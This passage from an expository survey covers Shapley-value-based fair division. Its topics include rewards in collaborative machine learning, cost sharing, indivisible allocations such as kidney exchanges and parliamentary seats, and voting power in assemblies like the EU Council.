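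If A and B could produce the full 12, no positive ρ would be low enough, so the power rule would have to give everyone the same program. Stability would require equal rewards only for B and C, so the rule would remove the distinction between A and the others unnecessarily.

Sim and colleagues weaken an owner's model by adding random noise to the other owners' data before training. The owner's own data stay clean, so the owner cannot improve the model later by training on them again. With no noise the model is worth v(N), and with unlimited noise it is worth no more than a model the owner could train alone.

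One test of the rule used artificial data with three owners. The first had data across the full range of an input, while the second and third had half of the range each, which made their data especially valuable to each other. The owners' Shapley values were 34.57, 29.24 and 30.78. Proportional rewards gave all three more than they could get alone, but the second and third could do better as a pair. Lowering ρ to its limit gave the third owner a model as valuable as the one it could train with the second.

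In that experiment, value means information about the model's parameters, and more information does not always improve predictions. In tests on diabetes and housing data, about 15 per cent of the time an owner's new model predicted worse than one trained on the owner's data alone. An owner that judges models by their predictions could therefore leave even though the rewards count as stable under the formula.

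*Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards* (2021) adapts the rule to reward owners with synthetic data instead of a model, and *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) uses it when owners want to keep their data private.

### Counting relative improvements

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) keeps the power rule but measures an owner's contribution as the percentage by which it improves the group's model, rather than the amount it adds. The paper averages these percentages over all orders of arrival, as with the ordinary Shapley value. It counts the percentage as zero when the group before the owner has no value, so an owner gets no credit in orders where it arrives first.

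If B joins A in the hospital game, the value rises from 3 to 9, an improvement of 200 per cent. If B joins C, it rises from 9 to 11, an improvement of 22 per cent. The average improvement over the six orders is 0.13 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.64 for C.

At ρ = 1 the rewards would be (2.48, 8.21, 12), so A would get less than the 3 it could produce alone. The limits on ρ have the same form as before, with the new averages in place of the Shapley values. They are 0.88 if nobody is to do better alone and 0.76 for stability. At 0.76 the rewards are (3.64, 9, 12). (The paper prints the stability condition with its inequality reversed, but the limit itself is correct.)

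Filter and colleagues argue that their version is fairer to small contributors, but their example misstates how the ordinary Shapley value works. The ordinary value gives more to an owner who raises a model's accuracy from 10 to 20 per cent than to one who raises it from 90 to 92, because the first adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 2. They write that it gives more to the second.

Their simulation has seven agents numbered 1 to 7, and a group's value is the square root of the sum of its members' numbers. They report that the lowest-ranked agents do better under the new rule, but the published formulas give the opposite result for agent 1. At ρ = 1, its reward is 22 per cent of the highest under the ordinary Shapley value but only 13 per cent under the ratio-based one. The lower reward is 0.68, less than the 1 it could produce alone.

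This happens because a large dataset can double or triple the value of a small group, while a small dataset hardly improves a large group. The ordinary Shapley value reduces this difference by also counting what each agent is worth alone, which the ratio-based version leaves out. Hospital A loses for the same reason. The new rule may still suit a project where only improvements to other people's models should count, but it does not reliably help small contributors.

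The theoretical result is more convincing. Filter and colleagues prove that their rewards satisfy the same fairness conditions as those of Sim and colleagues, except for two that they had to weaken slightly. For example, two owners may get the same reward if they add the same value to every non-empty group, even if one has better data on its own. The conditions therefore do not determine a unique rule, but this was already true because the original power rule satisfies the fairness conditions for any ρ between 0 and 1.

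For the original hospital game, the approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Rewards for A, B and C | Single answer | Larger contribution earns more | Who departs from proportional rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum index | 4, 9, 12 | Yes, in this game | Only with an added condition | B |
| Maximum index | 4.15 to 4.24, 9, 12 | No | Only with an added condition | Mainly B |
| Loosemore-Hanby | 4.2, 9, 12 | Yes, in this game | Only with an added condition | Mainly B |
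| Power rule | 5.50, 9, 12 | Yes, once ρ is chosen | Always | A and B |
| Ratio-based power rule | 3.64, 9, 12 | Yes, once ρ is chosen | By its own measure | A and B |

The power rule is easier to explain and apply, because the agency chooses only one number, but minimising an index disturbs the proportions less. A sensible compromise would be to minimise an index of shares, require equal rewards for equal contributions, and then check whether giving the smallest owners a slightly better model would harm anyone.

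### Equal-profit methods

Companies that share costs have used a similar approach for longer. Suppose several firms can transport their goods more cheaply together than separately. Firm i would pay cᵢ alone and pays yᵢ in the group, so its relative saving is 1 − yᵢ/cᵢ. The *equal profit method* finds the stable payments that make these relative savings as equal as possible. *The multi-port berth allocation problem with speed optimization* (2020), a study of ship scheduling, traces the method to Frisk and others (2010).

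The method minimises a number z under these conditions:

- For every pair of firms, yᵢ/cᵢ − yⱼ/cⱼ is at most z.
- The payments add up to the cost of serving everyone together.
- No group pays more than it would cost to serve that group separately.
- No payment is negative.

All the conditions are linear, so standard software can solve the problem. But there is one condition for each possible group, so the number of conditions doubles with every firm that joins. Chen needs only one stability condition per owner because the reward he studies can be copied.

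Dahlberg, Göthe-Lundgren and Engevall (2017) point out in *A note on the nonuniqueness of the Equal Profit Method* that the method can have infinitely many solutions. Suppose four firms, A, B, C and D, would pay 10 each if they bought a service separately, or 32 in total if they bought it together. B, C and D could get it for 22 without A, and A and B could get it for 16 without the others. B, C and D will then pay at most 22 together, so A has to pay 10 and saves nothing. A and B will pay at most 16 together, so B pays at most 6.

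The largest gap in relative savings, between A and B, is therefore at least 40 percentage points. C and D must pay the remaining 16. If no other group has a better option, they can split it 8 and 8, 6 and 10, or anywhere in between without increasing that gap. The method does not require an equal split, though that seems the natural choice. Dahlberg and colleagues propose a modified version with only one solution.

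The same idea can be applied to the hospitals by comparing their rewards per unit of Shapley value. C gets 12/6 = 2 and B gets 9/4 = 2.25. Any reward for A from 4 to 4.5 gives a ratio between these two, so the largest gap is always 0.25. The answer is even less definite than with Chen's maximum index, but it is easier to compute, because Chen's ratios of one reward to another are not linear.

The method bases what a firm should pay on what it would pay alone, and considers how much the firm saves the others only where stability requires it. If firms that would pay the same alone save the others very different amounts, the Shapley value is a better starting point.

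*TSO-DSOs Stable Cost Allocation for the Joint Procurement of Flexibility* (2021) applies the method to operators of electricity grids. It notes that the costs assigned in separate games generally do not sum to those assigned in the combined game. It also says that the method can break the dummy-player rule, under which a firm that saves the others nothing pays its own full cost. This seems mistaken, since stability guarantees the rule. In a stable allocation, the others pay no more than they would without the firm, and the firm pays no more than it would alone.

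### If the reward is money

When the rewards are copied models, keeping the group together usually makes them more equal, because the agency can improve the smaller owners' models without taking anything from the largest. But dividing money more equally can make the group less stable, because it leaves less for the largest.

*Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) considers payments that mix the Shapley value with equal division. In one example, players 1 and 2 can produce 1 together, and player 3 adds nothing. The Shapley value gives players 1 and 2 ½ each, which is stable. If the payments are three quarters Shapley value and one quarter equal division, players 1 and 2 get 0.458 each, or 0.917 in total, so they would do better to leave player 3 behind. The same is true in this example for any positive weight on equal division.

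For games in which a player always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one, the Shapley value itself is stable. The paper gives the lowest weight on the Shapley value that keeps the mixture stable. For a group S that would get too little under equal division, this weight is

(v(S) − e(S)) / (φ(S) − e(S))

where e(S) and φ(S) are the group's total payments under equal division and under the Shapley value. The highest such weight over all groups is the one to use. In the example it is 1.

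In other games the Shapley value may be unstable from the start. *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (2026) compares ways to share the gains from trading electricity among households and other small producers. The Shapley value spread the gains most evenly, with the lowest Gini index at every point in time, but it does not guarantee stability. Of the rules compared, only the *nucleolus* does. It makes the most dissatisfied group as content as possible, then the next, and so on.

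Some games have no stable division of money. For these games, *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends the *least core*, which keeps the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. In the hospital game, C could produce 9 alone, and A and B could produce 9 together, but there is only 12 to divide, so either C or the pair must fall at least 3 short. The least core gives C 6, A between 1 and 3, and B the rest. The Shapley value of (2, 4, 6) is one of these divisions, so no other division of the money is more stable by this measure.

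Ni and colleagues tested the method on four organisations that jointly detect attacks on computer networks. They assume profit is proportional to the model's quality score. A cloud provider scored 0.49 alone and a university 0.46, while the two together scored 0.70. They treat this pair as the strongest threat to leave the group, and give the university a larger share to prevent that.

But under their own assumption the two would earn 0.94 by working separately, which is better than leaving as a pair. The pair could credibly threaten to leave if each member could use the joint model in full. Chen's test of stability and the one for money differ on this point, and applying the wrong test can send rewards to the wrong participants.

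A group can also combine the two kinds of reward. *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet) studies how owners can fairly trade money for better models. This could help a group like the hospitals, because B could accept money instead of a program worth 9 if someone is willing to pay it.

### Owners who misreport their data

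Everything so far assumes that the owners submit their real data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail under the measure of value in the 2020 paper. An owner can make its data seem more informative by submitting the same records several times, which raises both its Shapley value and its reward.

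Their solution is to value each group's data by how well the resulting model predicts a test set the owners have not seen. Copied records then make the model too confident, which lowers its expected score. For Bayesian models, they prove that an owner maximizes its expected Shapley value by submitting its real data, if it believes the others do the same.

The proof does not extend to rewards scaled by the largest Shapley value, as in the proportional and power rules. An owner's data can also affect that largest value, so data that lowers the owner's Shapley value might still raise the owner's reward. Under the power rule, the submitted data can also affect rewards through ρ if the agency sets ρ at its stability limit, which depends on that data.

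The agency can avoid the first problem by fixing the scale in advance, for example from past projects, and capping the reward at the most it can give. Honesty is then still a best choice, but other choices may be equally good. In one experiment, an owner that submitted three copies of its data reached the cap and got the same reward as an honest owner. Fixing the scale in advance also means that the largest contributor may receive less than v(N), in which case the group would no longer be stable under Chen's condition.

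## Dividing whole units by Shapley value

Some joint rewards, such as parliamentary seats or kidney transplants, come in units that nobody can split or copy. Anyone who divides them by Shapley value has to round, just as they would when dividing seats by vote share.

Suppose the three hospitals, whose Shapley values are (2, 4, 6), receive five identical scanners. Their quotas are 0.83, 1.67 and 2.5. A and B have the largest fractional parts, so the largest remainders method gives 1-2-2.

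D'Hondt leaves a three-way tie for the last two scanners. C takes the first scanner with a quotient of 6, B the second with 4 and C the third with 3. All three hospitals then have a quotient of 2. The possible results for A, B and C are 1-2-2, 1-1-3 and 0-2-3. The highest advantage ratio is 1.2 in each, but the Loosemore-Hanby index differs, at 10, 13.3 and 16.7 per cent respectively.

Exact ties are much more common here than in elections with thousands of voters, where they are rare. In a three-player game with whole-number values, every Shapley value is a multiple of 1/6, so ties occur easily.

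### Equal players, unequal shares

If two players can produce one unit together and nothing alone, each has a Shapley value of ½. Only one of them can have the unit, so any rule has to break symmetry. It also has to give up additivity, because an additive rule that gives player 1 the unit must give player 1 both units when the same two players produce two, although each player's Shapley value is then exactly 1.

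A lottery would at least give the players equal chances. If the division is repeated, the organisers can also make up for the rounding later. Benedek, Biró and colleagues studied this in *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes* (2021). In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. When countries pool their patients, each country's Shapley value sets a target number of transplants. The organisers consider only solutions with the most transplants overall, pick the one closest to the targets, and carry the differences forward as credits.

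In one example, the targets for three countries are 0.67, 2.67 and 0.67. The only solution that maximizes the number of transplants gives them 1, 2 and 1, so the second country is owed 0.67 of a transplant. In the next round, the Shapley values are 1.33, 0.33 and 0.33, and adjusting them for the credits gives targets of 1, 1 and 0. One of the two available solutions meets these targets exactly.

Benedek and colleagues simulated 24 rounds with 15 countries of equal size. The gaps between targets and transplants added up to 0.52 per cent of all transplants, compared with more than 13.8 per cent when the program ignored the targets. The Loosemore-Hanby index is half of each figure. The program chose the solution closest to the targets by leximax, which compares the largest gaps first. Minimising only the largest gap would have made the total gap about two thirds higher.

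### The Indivisible Shapley Value

For a single division, Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues propose the *Indivisible Shapley Value* in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2026). Each player gets its Shapley value rounded up or down, so the dummy-player axiom holds. The method also satisfies efficiency, but not symmetry or additivity.

Largest remainders has all these properties too, but it ignores the claims of groups. Suppose three right-wing parties are jointly entitled to two seats, two left-wing parties are jointly entitled to one, and no smaller group is entitled to anything. The Shapley values are 0.67 for each right-wing party and 0.5 for each left-wing one, so largest remainders gives all three seats to the right and none to the left. The left-wing parties' joint claim to a seat can be read from the characteristic function but not from the five Shapley values.

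The new method works as follows when every group's value is a whole number:

1. Give each player the whole part of its Shapley value, and subtract those units from the value of every group the player belongs to. Players with nothing left to claim drop out.
2. Rank the others by the fraction that remains.
3. Give one unit to the highest-ranked player whose absence would cost the rest at least one unit.
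4. Remove that player and recalculate what each group can claim. This is either its old value or its value with the removed player's help minus the unit just paid, whichever is higher.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no units are left.

In the example, a right-wing party takes the first seat. The other two right-wing parties can now claim only one seat between them, and one of them takes it. The third still has the highest fraction, but its group can claim no more seats, so the method skips it and gives the last seat to a left-wing party. The tie-break in the ranking determines which right-wing party gets no seat.

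The Loosemore-Hanby index is 38.9 per cent for this result and 33.3 per cent for largest remainders, so respecting the groups' claims makes the result somewhat less proportional. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that in *convex* games with whole-number values, the result is stable by the test for money and has the lowest Loosemore-Hanby, Gallagher and Lijphart indices among all stable results that round each Shapley value up or down. (A game is convex if a player always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.) The theorem does not cover indices based on ratios, such as Sainte-Laguë and D'Hondt.

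Other games may have no stable result. Suppose any two of four players can produce one unit, and all four can produce two. However the two units are divided, at least two players get nothing, although they could produce a unit by themselves. A modified version of the method still hands out every unit and rounds each Shapley value up or down, but it can't guarantee stability. For the five scanners, with the hospitals' values scaled to a total of five, it gives 1-2-2, the same as largest remainders.

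The units can also be distinct objects of equal value. Czarnecki and colleagues give the example of five hunters with four sets of antlers, each of which can go only to someone who was on the hunt it came from. The hunters' Shapley values are 0.67, 0.67, 1.17, 0.83 and 0.67. The method gives one set each to the third and fourth hunters and to two of the other three. For problems of this kind, a matching algorithm finds both how many objects each person gets and a valid assignment without checking every possible group.

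### Seats, image regions and a joint list

Czarnecki and colleagues first applied the method to an experiment from the 2002 French presidential election. They treated candidates as parties, counted each voter's top three choices as approvals, and divided 100 seats among the parties. A group of parties can claim seats in proportion to the number of voters who approve only parties in that group. The Shapley value therefore splits each ballot equally among the parties on it.

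They compared the result with Proportional Approval Voting (PAV). PAV gives a parliament one point for each voter's first representative from a party that voter approves, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and chooses the parliament with the most points. The score depends only on how many such representatives each voter has, not on which parties they belong to. If every voter approves the same two parties, PAV may give all the seats to one of them, whereas the Indivisible Shapley Value splits them equally.

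In the French data, small and extreme parties did worse under PAV, while the Indivisible Shapley Value stayed closer to the actual vote but still moved some seats from the far right to more moderate parties. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute this shift to voters' willingness to compromise, but the data conversion probably explains part of it. The conversion put three approvals on every ballot, so a voter's favourite got only a third of that voter's vote, even if the voter would have approved nobody else.

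The second application selects the parts of an image that most affect how a program classifies it. The players are 247 regions of a photograph of a brown bear. A group's value is the probability that the program still recognises the bear when an average of other images replaces all the other regions. There are too many groups to list, so a sampling version of the method estimates each region's Shapley value and how much of that value depends on each of the others. When the method selects a region, it lowers the values of the others, especially those that depend most on the selected region.

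Choosing the ten regions with the highest Shapley values put seven of them on the bear's shoulders, while the new method spread its ten out more. Over 100 images, the new method's selections had 27 per cent less total Shapley value than the top ten and 89 per cent less synergy, the value that regions create jointly. Czarnecki and colleagues call the loss of Shapley value small, though it is more than a quarter. The results show that the selections are more varied, but not that they explain the program's decisions better. The researchers also added a constant to every region's Shapley value to remove negative ones, so the entitlements were not quite the original values.

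The third application concerns three Polish opposition parties that considered a joint list in 2023 but ran separately. Civic Coalition won 157 seats, Third Way 65 and New Left 26. D'Hondt favours large lists, so with the same votes a joint list would have won 265 seats, 17 more than the three won separately. The Indivisible Shapley Value gives the parties 160, 72 and 33 of these seats, so the two smaller parties gain seven each and the largest gains three. Dividing the 265 in proportion to the seats each party won alone would give them 168, 69 and 28. The Shapley division is not stable, since some of the parties could do better without the rest. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that a joint list of only Third Way and New Left would be the most stable.

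### When seats match votes but power does not

Shapley values can also measure what parties receive, as in Laakso's study of power in Finnish parliaments. In a vote, a party's Shapley value is the chance that it turns a losing group into a winning one when the parties join in random order. This measure of power is called the *Shapley-Shubik index*.

Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, give a small example with three members who have 4, 2 and 1 votes. Suppose these are the seats of three parties that won exactly 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the popular vote. Every index that compares seats with votes then shows perfect proportionality. The last column compares the popular vote with power instead:

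| Seats needed | Power of A (4 seats) | Power of B (2 seats) | Power of C (1 seat) | Loosemore-Hanby, votes against power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42.9 |
| 5 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.9 |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 21.4 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 23.8 |

Power depends only on which groups can reach the threshold. If five seats are needed, A needs either B or C, so B's second seat adds nothing to B's power. If six are needed, only B can help A reach the threshold, so C's seat gives C no power.

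Luxembourg was once in C's position. In the original Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, it had one vote, the other five members had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and a decision needed 12. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only case in which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the outcome.

### The linear Shapley rule

If voting power is not proportional to voting weight, an assembly that wants to represent people equally has to choose weights based on the power they give each delegate. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2016) proposes a way to do this for an assembly to which each country or district sends one delegate. The goal is to give every citizen the same chance of determining the outcome.

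In their model, citizens hold positions along a line, such as more or less tax. Each delegate adopts the position of the median citizen in their constituency. In a constituency of n people, a citizen's chance of being that median is 1/n. The median citizen's position decides the outcome only if the delegate is pivotal in the assembly, so a citizen's chance of deciding the outcome is the delegate's chance of being pivotal divided by n. This is equal for all citizens if the delegates' chances of being pivotal are proportional to their constituencies' populations.

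If people in the same constituency tend to share opinions, any order of the delegates along the line is about equally likely. A delegate's chance of being pivotal is then their Shapley value. The *linear Shapley rule* therefore sets the weights so that the Shapley values, rather than the weights themselves, are proportional to population.

Kurz and colleagues give an example with four constituencies and a simple majority:

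| Population | Power if weights equal population | Power if weights are 40, 25, 25 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 50% | 41.7% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 24% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 9% | 16.7% | 8.3% |

With population as the weight, the largest and smallest constituencies together have 51 per cent, so the smallest is as useful a partner to the largest as either of the middle two. With the adjusted weights, they have exactly 50 per cent, which is not a majority. This small change in the weights lowers the Loosemore-Hanby index between population and power from 15.7 to 1.0 per cent.

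Finding such weights also means minimising a deviation index, but this is harder than dividing seats because changing one weight can alter everyone's power. With up to eight constituencies, a computer can try every possible voting game. With more than about ten, exact solutions take a lot of computing, and faster searches may miss the best weights.

Even the best weights can leave a large gap, because there are only nine different simple-majority games with four members. If the populations are 49, 33, 9 and 9 per cent, the index can't go below 15.7 per cent. (Kurz and colleagues name powers of 41.7, 25, 25 and 8.3 per cent as the closest possible, but weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1 give 33.3, 33.3, 16.7 and 16.7, which is slightly closer.)

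Adding members to an assembly does not always make power proportional to weight. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) describes an assembly where one member has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 2. Under simple majority, the small member has no power when there are three large members, but as much power as each of them when there are four.

Kurz and colleagues also tested the rule on the 28 states then in the European Union. They added up the absolute differences between each citizen's influence and an equal share, at decision thresholds of 50 per cent of the total weight and 74 per cent, the level set by the Treaty of Nice. The linear Shapley rule had a lower total than population weights at both thresholds, however strongly citizens of the same state shared opinions, and its advantage was larger at 74 per cent.

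The rule's total was already close to zero when the correlation between opinions within a state was only about 0.00001. The median of millions of independent opinions hardly varies, so even a tiny shared shift determines the order of the delegates.

Without shared opinions, the medians of large constituencies vary less than those of small ones, so delegates from large constituencies are more often in the middle and need less weight. Power should then instead be proportional to the square root of population, a rule the statistician Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 for independent yes-or-no votes. Kurz and colleagues think independence may suit a federation whose people move around a lot, such as the United States, but not a union of nations. Their own rule also assumes that delegates follow the median citizen, which real ministers may not do.

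The EU now requires the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. Petróczy and Csató calculated each state's power under this rule, and their figures give a Loosemore-Hanby index of 7.7 per cent between population and power. Germany's power is close to proportional, at 17.9 per cent for 18.6 per cent of the population, while Malta's share of power is about seven times its share of the population. Twenty of the 27 states have a larger share of power than of population, but only a quarter of EU citizens live in them.

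This is partly deliberate, since counting states as well as people is meant to protect small states. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed setting both thresholds at 60 per cent. Petróczy and Csató found that this would shift power strongly towards small states, although no state's population or formal voting weight would change.
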